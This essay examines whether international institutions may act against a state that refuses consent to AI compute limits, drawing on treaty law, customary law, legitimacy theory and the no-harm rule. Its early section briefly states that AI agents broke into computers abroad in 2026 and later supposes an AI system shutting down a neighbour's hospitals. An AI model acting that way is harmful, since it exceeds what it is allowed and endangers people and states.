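# Can International Institutions Act on Global AI Risks Without State Consent? Law, Legitimacy and Precedents

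## State consent and its limits

International law is the body of rules that states treat as binding in their dealings with one another. No assembly of governments has a general power to bind states the way a national legislature binds citizens, including those who voted against its members. For the most part, a state is bound only by what it has agreed to. State consent is a state's agreement to be bound by a rule or to let others act on its territory. Requiring consent protects weak countries from strong ones, but it also allows a single government to stay outside a rule that all the others want, even when the danger affects them too.

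Advanced AI revives this old difficulty. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is developed in a few states, but a dangerous system could cause harm anywhere. A model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens people far from the data centre, and an AI agent can break into computers abroad, as agents did on a small scale in 2026. Most developers are companies, which do not sign treaties. International law reaches them largely through the state where they work, which may gain money and military advantage from their success.

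In a hypothetical case, a group of states has agreed on a compute limit, a cap on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model. The cap is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A state that has not joined the agreement, called a non-party, hosts a training run above the cap. It is also a hold-out state, because its refusal could defeat an arrangement the others accept. The host is a small state in version A and one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council in version B. In both versions, it has not attacked anyone or broken a promise.

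### Treaties and outsiders

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the law on treaties. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on an obligation only if the parties intended to create it and the state expressly accepts it in writing, so silence does not count as acceptance. An amendment does not bind existing parties that decline it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

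Many treaties require ratification, a formal act after signing by which a state commits itself. A state that has signed but not yet ratified such a treaty must still refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. If the host in the test case had signed but not ratified, a training run far above the limit might well have broken that duty. Because the host never signed, the agreement gives the other states no legal claim against it, however many of them there are.

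The Convention is arguably one of the few treaties that bind all states, according to LegaCarta's treaty database entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, even though Article 34 implies that it binds only its own parties. The entry's reason is that the Convention wrote down rules that were already customary law. Customary law can therefore bind a state to a rule that also appears in a treaty it never joined.

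### Rules that need no signature

Customary law is unwritten law that grows out of the conduct of states. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law, sets out the test for it in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018). Anyone who asserts a customary rule must show a general practice and, separately, that states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Habit alone does not create a legal duty. Governments almost always observe diplomatic protocol, for example, but they do so out of courtesy.

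Once a customary rule exists, it binds states in general, including those that did not help make it. States can help create such a rule by staying silent. Their failure to react to a practice may count as evidence that they accept it as law, if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A treaty may also record an existing custom, complete one that was already emerging, or prompt a practice that later becomes a new customary rule. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention expressly leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will bind non-parties as custom, so a government can refuse a treaty and still be bound by the same rule years later.

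Custom would be a slow route to a compute limit, and in version B it might be unavailable. In a 1969 case on the North Sea continental shelf, which the Commission quotes in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, accepted that custom can form quickly, but only if practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among states whose interests the rule specially affects. If few states host frontier AI, they are the obvious candidates for specially affected states. A permanent member of the Security Council that conducts the world's largest training runs could therefore keep the rule from forming by continuing them.

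Nuclear weapons provide a precedent for that outcome. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the Court saw an emerging belief that their use was illegal as such, but also a "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence", and it found no specific customary ban. A UN General Assembly resolution cannot by itself create custom either, and the Commission considers resolutions that attract negative votes unlikely to reflect it.

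The persistent objector rule offers a narrower exemption to a single state that opposed a customary rule while it was forming and continues to oppose it. The International Law Commission (2018) treats the conditions as strict in its official commentary. The state must object clearly, tell other states, and repeat the objection whenever silence would suggest it had dropped the objection. It must also prove that it qualifies for the exemption. A verbal or written objection is enough, so the host in the test case would not need to run a forbidden training run to protect its legal position, but it would have to object before the rule had formed.

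Holding such a position for decades is hard. The Commission gives the example of the territorial sea, the belt of water off a coast that belongs to the coastal state. Some governments opposed the emerging 12-mile maximum because they preferred three, four or six miles. They eventually gave up their objections as part of a wider package on the law of the sea, which looks like a bargain over many issues at once. A small state in the position of version A would probably face something similar.

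States cannot opt out of peremptory norms, even if they have objected from the start. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as permitting no derogation, and it voids any treaty that conflicts with one. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022), acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states is enough, and persistent objectors are not exempt.

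Governments disagree about how persistent objections affect peremptory norms. In a debate summarised by the United Nations, the British delegate argued that persistent objections to a rule are relevant to whether the community of states has accepted it as peremptory. The delegate of Cyprus replied, in effect, that the higher rank of these norms rules such objections out. The two positions can be partly reconciled if objections help to decide whether a norm becomes peremptory but lose their force once it has.

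The Commission's list of examples has eight entries:

- the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery and torture
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the basic rules of humanitarian law
- the right of self-determination

The list is open-ended, but nothing on it concerns dangerous technology. In the test case it mainly protects the host, because the ban on aggression prohibits neighbouring states from bombing it. International organisations cannot vote to remove that protection either, because in the Commission's view their decisions create no obligations to the extent that they conflict with a peremptory norm.

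### What the host may do, and what others may not do to it

If no treaty or custom forbids the training run, the host state will say that it is free to proceed. The classic authority for this position is the Lotus case. In 1926 the French steamship Lotus and the Turkish ship Boz-Kourt collided on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch, and France objected that Turkey needed a rule permitting it to do so. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey because no rule prohibited the prosecution. The judges reasoned that binding rules come from the free will of states and that restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed. This reasoning is the source of the Lotus presumption that states may do what no rule forbids.

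Most international lawyers now disapprove of the judgment. Andrew Serdy (2026), a former government official, defends it and thinks that critics often attack claims the judges never made. One such claim is that the absence of a prohibition gives a state a positive right, which then excuses any breach of its other duties. On Serdy's reading, a state may be free to do something and still be responsible for breaching another duty in the process. In the test case, the lack of a ban on large training runs would therefore not excuse the host state if the resulting system wrecked a neighbour's hospitals.

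Serdy says governments think like the Lotus judges 98 percent of the time. The figure is a quip from experience, but the later history of the case fits it. States disliked the result for ship collisions and changed it by treaty in 1952, 1958 and 1982.

A less quoted part of the judgment bars a state from exercising its power on the territory of another unless some rule permits it. The presumption of freedom covers what the host state does at home, but does not allow other states to send inspectors or police across the border.

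The Charter of the United Nations adds two more barriers. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which allows the Security Council to impose binding measures and authorise force. An AI agency outside the UN would get its powers from its founding treaty, and under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention that treaty would create no duties for a state that did not join.

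The rule of non-intervention limits the pressure that states may put on each other short of war. The International Court of Justice gave the rule its standard form in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States for supporting the contras, an armed movement fighting the Nicaraguan government. Under the rule, an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to influence a choice that each state may make freely, such as the choice of its political and economic system or its foreign policy.

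Funding, training and arming the contras had both elements. The United States had also stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these economic measures were lawful individually but argued that together they amounted to a systematic violation. The Court answered in one sentence that it was "unable to regard" them as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. Whether they broke a trade treaty between the two countries was a separate question. The ruling helps anyone who wants to put economic pressure on a hold-out state, but it is too brief to make clear how severe that pressure must be before it counts as coercion.

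Whether the host may freely decide on a training run is harder to settle. The Court held that international law contains no rules limiting any sovereign state's armaments, except those that the state accepts "by treaty or otherwise". The host's lawyers would argue that a state free to arm as it likes is surely free to train a model. But the Court also said in the same judgment that a state's domestic policy is its own affair provided that it violates no international obligation. If a general duty already covers dangerous training runs, the host's choice is not wholly free, and the first element of unlawful intervention becomes harder to establish. The words "or otherwise" also leave room for limits that a state has accepted through custom or UN membership.

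### Lawful and legitimate

All these rules concern legality, which is conformity with existing law. Legitimacy is a right to rule or act that others have reason to respect. An act can have one without the other. If a permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoed a measure against its own dangerous project, the veto would be lawful, but other governments might see no reason to respect the outcome. A commando raid that prevented a catastrophe could win wide approval and still be illegal.

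Tesón (1987), a legal scholar, argued that the Court's views on human rights, domestic jurisdiction and intervention in the Nicaragua judgment were wrong in law, and called the philosophical assumptions behind them "profoundly disturbing". A reader could reject Tesón's account of the law and still share the concern that the law, as the Court stated it, is unjust. But the Court also recalled its 1949 warning, in the Corfu Channel case, that a right of intervention would by its nature belong to the most powerful states. This concern about who can be trusted with such a right would still matter if the law changed.

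### Four degrees of consent

Consent comes in degrees, and a good deal of confusion about "acting without consent" comes from treating it as a switch.

| Degree of consent | Everyday example | Example between states |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent to the measure | A householder lets an engineer in to check the boiler. | A state ratifies a compute limit and admits inspectors to a named data centre. |
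| General consent given in advance | A flat owner joins a residents' association, votes against a new roof, loses, and pays a share. | A UN member carries out a Security Council decision that it opposed. |
| Consent under pressure | A shopkeeper installs sprinklers because no insurer will cover the shop without them. | A state joins an agreement so that others will lift a trade embargo. |
| No consent | Firefighters break down a door while the owner shouts at them to stop. | Other states destroy a data centre over the protest of its host. |

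Only specific consent is beyond dispute. A proposal for an international body to act "beyond consent" may involve general consent given in advance, consent under pressure, or no consent at all, and these differ greatly in law.

General consent is real consent, but a state can give it with little idea of what it will later cover. By joining the United Nations, a state promises under Article 25 of the Charter to obey Security Council decisions made in accordance with the Charter. A government that joined decades ago agreed to this procedure without knowing that it might one day produce an order about computer chips. Whether that consent is enough for such an order is partly a legal question, about the limits of the power that states gave the Council, and partly a question of legitimacy.

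Consent given under pressure is usually valid in law. Article 52 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* makes a treaty void if a state signed because of a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter, but it does not mention economic pressure. A host that joined the compute agreement under threat of invasion could later reject it as void. A host that joined to regain access to foreign chips would have a much weaker case, even if it felt it had no choice.

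Customary law is harder to place on the scale of consent. A state that watched a rule form and stayed silent arguably gave a weak, general consent. But the rule also binds states that came into existence after it formed, though they never had a chance to object. The lack of consent is clearer with peremptory norms, which bind even states that objected early and persistently.

In the test case, the degree of consent depends heavily on the version. If the Security Council ordered the small state in version A to stop its training run, it could rely on the general consent that state gave when it joined the UN. The permanent member in version B gave the same consent, but Article 27 of the Charter requires the concurring votes of the permanent members for such a decision, so that member could veto the order. Other states would then have to choose between putting pressure on it and acting without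 any consent. It would be better able to withstand both than almost any other country.

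## What could make action without consent legitimate

Even if other states have the legal power to act against the host without its agreement, that only partly settles whether they have the right to do so. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that the right to rule states comes mainly from those states' consent. Others think an international body can earn the right through what it achieves and how it works.

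*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines the right to rule by two conditions. Officials must be morally justified in making rules and penalizing disobedience. The people and states under the rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that does not depend on whether they like a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason.

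A single act can be right without such authority. A passer-by who breaks a car window to save a child from the heat does nothing wrong, but gains no authority over the car's owner. An AI agency that expects states to obey its orders year after year needs more than a justification for a single act.

### Consent as self-government

*State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (Besson, 2016) starts from the puzzle that states disagree, often reasonably, about what international law should require, yet the law binds none of them until they agree. The paper defends this role for consent with roughly the following democratic argument. People who reasonably disagree about a common rule each have a claim to an equal say in it. Citizens of a democracy have that say through their own state, and there is no world parliament to give them another. A rule that outsiders impose on a democratic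 state therefore takes away its citizens' only say.

The democratic argument for state consent protects some states better than others, because it applies to democratic states that deal with each other as political equals, and to consent that is free, fair and informed. A military ruler who rejects a compute limit, for example, does so without a mandate from voters. Besson, in *Law Beyond the State*, also claims only that consent has a democratic justification, not that it is the ground of legitimacy or the test of valid law.

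Lister (2011) defends consent by drawing on John Locke, who held that governments get their authority from the consent of the people they govern. Critics of Locke commonly object that hardly any citizen has ever given such consent. States are different because there are only about two hundred of them, and they sign and ratify treaties one at a time. Lister concludes that actual consent is a possible and appropriate source of legitimacy for much of international law, except for the enforcement of peremptory norms, narrowly understood. A compute limit is not a peremptory norm, so on this account the host state's refusal would still count.

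But the host's neighbours have not consented to the risk either. *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012) illustrates the general point with OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. Its members have all agreed to its practices, but most of the countries those practices harm had no say. Requiring consent protects a state from rules it dislikes, but not from what other states do when there is no rule.

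A defender of consent can answer that self-government never included the right to endanger other people. Kumm (2016) treats a state's authority over its own affairs as a presumption, so the state decides what counts as a problem and how its law should respond unless there are good reasons for international law to step in. This reply keeps consent as the default, but only for mostly domestic matters, and a training run that could harm people on other continents does not fit that category well. Someone still has to judge whether the danger is real, and governments may disagree about that.

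### Consent as a shield for weak states

A more practical argument for requiring consent is that powerful states would otherwise write the rules for everyone else. The UN Security Council's record gives this fear some support. Guzman cites a 2009 count of 477 resolutions under the Council's binding Chapter VII powers and observes that, with few exceptions, they targeted "small, weak, or unpopular states".

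Buchanan and Keohane think this protection isn't worth its drawbacks. Many governments systematically violate their citizens' rights, and such a government has no legitimacy to pass on when it signs a treaty. Requiring every state's consent for an institution to be legitimate would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They add that weak states form a majority in multilateral institutions. They think weak states generally have more to fear from strong states acting outside these institutions than from strong states dominating the institutions.

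That last point is most convincing where the number of states matters. It is weaker for the Security Council, where five states have a veto, and it might also be weak for an AI agency if a few countries held most of the chips and expertise.

Consent may not protect weak states very well. In the 1990s developing countries accepted strict rules on patents and copyright, known as TRIPs, as part of the deal that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). On one reading, they did so in return for better access to rich markets. Guzman also sets out another reading, in which the WTO was about to replace the old trading system, so a country that refused TRIPs would have lost its place in world trade. These countries consented either way, but Buchanan and Keohane doubt that such consent can confer much legitimacy, because a weak state has little choice but to join the WTO. The same doubt would apply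 to a small host that joined the compute agreement to get its chip supply back, even if its signature was legally valid.

### What it costs to give every state a veto

Guzman's main argument against requiring consent is that the requirement preserves the status quo by blocking many changes that would benefit states as a whole. A state that expects to lose from a rule will refuse it, so a rule that needs every state's consent has to be what economists call a Pareto improvement, which makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Many rules would fail that test but still be Kaldor-Hicks improvements, in which the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not anyone compensates the losers.

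Suppose a host state would lose 10 units of whatever governments value under a compute limit, while nine other states would gain 3 units each. The nine would gain 27 in total, so the world would be 17 better off, but the host would still refuse. The nine could give the host 12 and keep 15. In practice, each of the nine would like the other eight to compensate the host, and the host, knowing that its signature is worth 27 to them, might ask for 25.

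States do sometimes strike such bargains. The trade rounds that led to the WTO worked by consensus, and under them average tariffs in industrial countries fell from about 40 percent to less than 4 percent. But only 23 states negotiated the original agreement. By 2012 the WTO had 153 members, and its latest round had been stuck for years. Guzman attributes this to bargaining becoming much harder as the number of parties grows.

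Defenders of consent reply that states obey the rules they have accepted and tend to ignore the others. Guzman answers that a rule can be worthwhile even if states only partly obey it. War crimes occur in most wars, but the ban on them is useful if it makes them rarer. States also break many rules they have accepted.

A stronger objection is that a state's agreement is the best available evidence that a rule will not harm it, so without it more bad rules will get through. Guzman concedes this, but sees no reason to think that the present system strikes the right balance between stopping bad rules and allowing good ones. The objection matters more for a compute limit than for a tariff, because if governments disagree about how dangerous large training runs are, they also disagree about whether the limit benefits the world at all.

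Guzman is a strong critic of consent but proposes a mild remedy. A world body that could bind objecting states seems utopian to Guzman, at least for now. Guzman instead recommends that international organisations issue more soft law, meaning standards that are not legally binding, and that other states press reluctant ones to follow it.

Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, describes two deficits in treaty law: a participation deficit, because states that matter can stay out, and a compliance deficit, because nobody can reliably make members comply. Binding states without their consent reduces the first but tends to worsen the second. A state that dislikes such a rule will often find it easier to disobey, perhaps in secret, than to renegotiate or leave. With AI, a hidden training run could be worse for other countries than an open one.

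The severity of the trade-off depends on what a state gains by cheating. Suppose the host values mutual restraint at 4, running while the others hold back at 3, running when everyone runs at 1, and holding back while the others run at 0. The host then prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a binding rule can help by creating that trust.

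If running while the others hold back is worth 5 instead of 3, the host does better by running no matter what the others do. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, and an order alone will not change the host's decision. Helfer finds that rules made without consent work best against international terrorism, where the incentives often resemble an assurance game. They work less well for the global environment and worst for human rights. A government that only fears falling behind in AI might welcome a rule that binds everyone, but one that expects a lasting military lead from its training run probably would not.

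Helfer uses "nonconsensual law" narrowly, to mean rules that bind a member of a treaty or organisation even though the member has not accepted the particular rule. One could object that the member consented when it joined. Helfer replies that new duties still add to the burdens of membership, even if the state endorsed the procedure, and that leaving is often impractical. This explains why a state might disobey, but not why its earlier promise should be disregarded, so general consent given in advance seems the better description.

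Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined how far consent has given way in competition law, climate change and terrorist financing. Krisch found that international law has kept much of its consensual character, but that governments increasingly bypass it through informal arrangements and unilateral measures. Consent plays a smaller part in these, and they often place strong states above weak ones. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, point out that the article mainly describes the trend and does not judge it.

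Krisch's finding complicates the argument that requiring consent protects weak states. If every state can veto formal rules, powerful states may act elsewhere, in settings where weak states have no vote and no one has to explain decisions to them. A small country might then be better off in a formal body where it has a vote, even if other members can outvote it.

### The arithmetic of hold-outs

A veto does the most damage when a single state's conduct can harm everyone. Suppose ten states are capable of a training run above the limit, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of going ahead with one. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 percent. With two capable states, that chance is 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10 percent.

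| Capable states (invented numbers) | Chance that at least one defects |
|---|---|
| Ten, each with a 5% chance | 40% |
| Nine, each with a 5% chance | 37% |
| Two, each with a 5% chance | 10% |
| Ten, each with a 1% chance | 10% |
| Nine with a 5% chance, and one certain to defect | 100% |

Removing one ordinary state from the ten hardly changes the chance that at least one defects. Stopping a state that is certain to defect, like the host in the test case, cuts that chance from 100 to 37 percent. Cutting each of the ten states' chance of defecting to 1 percent helps about as much as reducing their number to two.

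The assumption of independence is doubtful, since governments watch and copy each other. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of any defection would fall to 5 percent, but a defection would mean ten runs at once. Also, not every forbidden run would lead to a catastrophe. If one in ten did, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 percent with ten states and 1 percent with two, assuming at most one run per state.

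Where one failure could harm everyone, these numbers give other states a strong reason to constrain those that withhold consent. They do not show who may decide that a state is dangerous, or how anyone may stop it. The same arithmetic is also a reason not to let each state decide for itself. If ten states each claimed the right to attack a suspicious data centre, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of misreading the evidence and attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would also be about 40 percent.

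### Judging the institution

If single states should not decide alone, an institution has to, and it needs some justification for doing so. Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard of legitimacy, the Complex Standard, that falls between unanimous state consent and world democracy. They consider world democracy out of reach because there is no global public and many states are undemocratic.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard keeps a weaker form of the consent requirement. An institution is presumed illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, but not every such state has to agree. They argue that a body created to restrain unjust wars would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war opposed it. An AI agency could make much the same argument about a democratic permanent member in version B. That state would reply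 that the comparison assumes its training run is wrong, which is the point in dispute.

The consent of democracies is not enough either, partly because democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add three criteria. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery (minimal moral acceptability). It must provide something states could not otherwise get, and that no feasible alternative would provide much better (comparative benefit). Its conduct must also match its own procedures and goals reasonably well (institutional integrity).

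Buchanan and Keohane's example of failed integrity is the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. In the 1990s the UN let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil under strict controls to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil, and more than half of the companies involved in the programme paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks. Buchanan and Keohane thought the most damning charge was that UN overseers had not followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

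Outsiders can rarely check all this for themselves, so the standard also requires accountability and transparency. Accountability depends on a set of standards, information about whether officials meet them, and someone who can penalize officials who do not. Institutions must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but that does not ensure that the people its rules affect have any real part in its decisions. Outsiders must therefore be able to challenge whom an institution answers to, and officials must give public reasons for their more important policies. If officials keep refusing to give reasons, outsiders may reasonably suspect that they are hiding serious failings.

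An AI agency would find it hard to be open about its evidence, because it would hold details of dangerous capabilities and company secrets that it could not safely publish. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions to openness, but if the agency demanded a shutdown on secret evidence, states would struggle to check whether the demand was justified. Letting cleared experts from rival states examine the evidence might partly solve this.

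Buchanan and Keohane call their three substantive criteria "counting principles", meaning that the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. A critic could fairly object that this leaves open how many are enough, and that a government that wants to act will interpret the criteria generously. Buchanan and Keohane would probably answer that the standard has to help people with different moral views decide which institutions to support, and that a stricter test would require more agreement than those people have. On their account, legitimacy gives states a reason to comply or not to interfere, but it doesn't imply a right to use force against them. They address preventive force in a separate proposal with its own safeguards.

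### Authority through better judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based authority on the service it provides to the people under it. Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me ...* that, on this service conception, authority is justified to the extent that its subjects are more likely to do what reason requires by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A directive then replaces the reasons behind it, so the subject does not weigh it against them. For example, a captain who takes a harbour pilot on board does best to follow the pilot's instructions rather than average them with guesses about where the rocks are.

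The legal philosopher John Tasioulas has applied Raz's conception of authority to international law. On this view, a rule's authority over a state depends on whether the state would act better by following it, so the state's consent is not essential. An international agency might therefore have authority over a government with no AI specialists but not over one whose experts are better than the agency's.

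That is awkward in version B, where the host may know more about large training runs than anyone else. But the host also has its own reasons to go ahead, while other countries bear much of the risk. An agency that knew somewhat less but had no stake in the result could still judge better.

The title of Himma's article states the obvious objection, that being smarter than other people does not entitle anyone to give them orders. Raz's second condition partly answers this by requiring that acting correctly matter more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse fails that condition, and perhaps so does a nation's choice of its form of government. A decision about a training run that could harm the whole world more plausibly meets it. This weakens the host state's claim to decide alone but does not show who should decide instead, because several rival bodies might all judge better than the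 host.

### Fair agreement between states

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano wants that decision to be as democratic as a world of separate states allows. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, he describes his project as applying democratic and cosmopolitan principles to international politics while accepting that states remain central. Martí's *Symposium on Thomas Christiano's Views on the Legitimacy of the International Order* calls the resulting model a fair democratic association of states, in which democratic states keep their autonomy.

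The argument is that individuals are entitled to a say because they live in a deeply interdependent world, and that their states represent them in international organisations by consenting to those organisations. Consent therefore counts for less when a government does not represent its people, or when a stronger state has dictated the terms. The second limit would apply to many agreements about AI, because a country that controls the supply of advanced chips can do serious harm to countries that refuse.

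*Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation* (Álvarez) objects that the model underrates how much international legitimacy constrains national democracies. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of their results, even if they are undemocratic and did not arise from free and fair agreement.

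Lefkowitz agrees with Christiano that people do not gain a right to global democracy merely because foreign decisions affect them. Lefkowitz's deeper reason is that countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens need a common legal order, one that substantially erodes sovereignty, to treat each other justly. Dangerous AI could make countries that interdependent on one subject. If a training run in one country could kill people everywhere, the case for common rules would become stronger for training runs, but not for schools or taxes.

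### Five tests for acting without consent

Lister would treat a state's refusal to consent as decisive on most questions, Guzman on far fewer. Their disagreement does not rule out five tests that apply to any measure against a state that refuses, whether an order, trade pressure, an inspection or an attack.

- Necessity: is the danger serious, and have milder means failed, including a fair offer to compensate the host? If the danger leaves no time to try them, would they clearly fail?
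- Fair say: did the host and the people at risk have a real part in the decision? Besson and Martí regard states as the institutions best organised to represent their peoples, but people whose government does not represent them need some other way to be heard.
- Equal application to the powerful: does the same rule reach the states that enforce it? Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.
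- Reviewability: can someone independent examine the evidence and reverse the decision?
- A limit in time: does the measure end unless its makers justify it again? Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an institution, and coercive measures need renewal even more.

An unnecessary measure against an unwilling state is hard to defend, however well it does on the other four tests. Those tests can be met to different degrees, and they should become stricter as the measure becomes more severe. An attack that kills people, for example, needs far more review than a published warning. In an emergency, a hearing might have to come after the measure is taken, which makes independent review and an early end date more important.

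Equal application is the biggest problem in the test case. Suppose the small state in version A and a permanent member are both training above the limit, and other states can stop only the small one. If each run has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping the small state lowers the combined risk from 19 to 10 percent. That benefit is large even if the treatment is unfair. But the small state could reasonably ask why it alone has to stop, and without a good answer it would have less reason to comply after the inspectors left.

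## Duties that bind states without a treaty

Customary law already obliges every state, whether small or a permanent member of the Security Council, to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. Lawyers call this the no-harm rule, and the standard of care is due diligence. Like other customary rules, it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It is less certain that the rule covers an AI training run, because arbitrators and judges developed it in disputes about smoke, naval mines and river water.

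### Smoke, mines and river water

The International Court of Justice traces the rule to the Trail Smelter arbitration. Sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had damaged farmland and forest across the border in Washington State, and Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This applied only if the case was serious and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

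The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. It held that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

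In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay over two planned mills on the river between them. The Court held in 2010 that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. It also held that a state must assess the likely effects of a project that could do serious harm across a border. Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising the mills before properly informing and consulting Argentina. But because Argentina could not prove harmful pollution, it won only a declaration that Uruguay had acted wrongly, and the one completed mill stayed open.

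These cases leave a gap where an AI system causes non-environmental harm without the government's knowledge. Trail Smelter and Pulp Mills concern environmental damage. Corfu Channel covers any right of another state, but only if the government knew what was happening. A release of an engineered pathogen might count as environmental harm, but an AI system shutting down a neighbour's hospitals hardly would. The neighbour would have to rely on Corfu Channel and prove that the government knew.

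### The climate opinion of 2025

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change. The Court answered in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, it unanimously affirmed that states have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm. The Court applied this duty to harm that many states cause together, rejecting some governments' argument that it covered only direct damage, such as one factory polluting one river.

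A state must do what it reasonably can to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. According to the Court, this means the state must regulate public and private operators, enforce the rules, and actively seek scientific information about the danger. Before a risky project starts, it must assess the risk, and sometimes notify and consult other states. It must take more care when the harm is more likely or more serious, and states with greater capabilities must do more.

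The Court added that a state must take current international standards into account, and that these may come from non-binding norms. A compute limit that the host in the test case never accepted could therefore affect how judges assess its conduct. If most states with relevant expertise regarded larger runs as unsafe without special precautions, the host would need a good explanation for taking none.

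*Climate*, from the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), notes that these duties also apply to states outside the climate treaties. According to the Court, such a state may be able to show that it meets its customary duties by cooperating as fully as the treaty members do. If it does not cooperate, it carries the full burden of showing that its policies are good enough. The Court required states to make good-faith efforts at some form of collective action, but not to conclude treaties. If the same duty to cooperate extends to AI, the host could refuse to sign the compute agreement but could not lawfully refuse to discuss the danger at all.

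The Court also held that states owe their climate duties to all other states (*erga omnes*), reasoning that all states share an interest in commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A state that has suffered no particular damage can therefore still demand that the offender stop, as Jackson and Paddeu (2026) explain in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*. A commentary published by the NUS Centre for International Law criticises the Court for explaining this conclusion too briefly, and predicts that states will become more reluctant to let it judge environmental disputes.

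A duty to prevent AI disasters may also be owed to everyone, depending on the risk. The case seems at least as strong for human extinction as for climate change, since a state cannot protect only some of its neighbours from extinction. A duty to prevent an AI agent from breaking into one ministry's database looks like an ordinary duty between two states.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

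Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have an international obligation to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Experts do not agree on how likely this outcome is, but they generally accept that the probability is above zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible.
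3. This principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk to humanity, not only environmental risks.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.
5. Precaution makes extinction by AI one of those threats despite the uncertainty, so states must regulate AI now.

If the argument works, the host owes this duty without having signed any agreement about AI. The duty would also fill a gap, because, as Druzin and colleagues point out, neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI directly addresses the risk of extinction.

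The third step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. In 2025 the International Court of Justice listed precaution, equity and sustainable development among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules. That is a smaller role than an independent duty to regulate every existential risk.

But the Court did treat precaution as part of due diligence. It agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state falls short of that standard if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". On this basis, one could argue more cautiously that precaution raises the level of care an existing duty demands, without creating a new duty. This argument seems stronger than the original, although it would still need either Corfu Channel or the right to life to extend it from environmental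 harm to AI.

It also requires more than a probability above zero. Almost any activity has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and governments cannot regulate every activity on that ground. "Plausible indications" are a higher bar. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that informed people take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure the risk.

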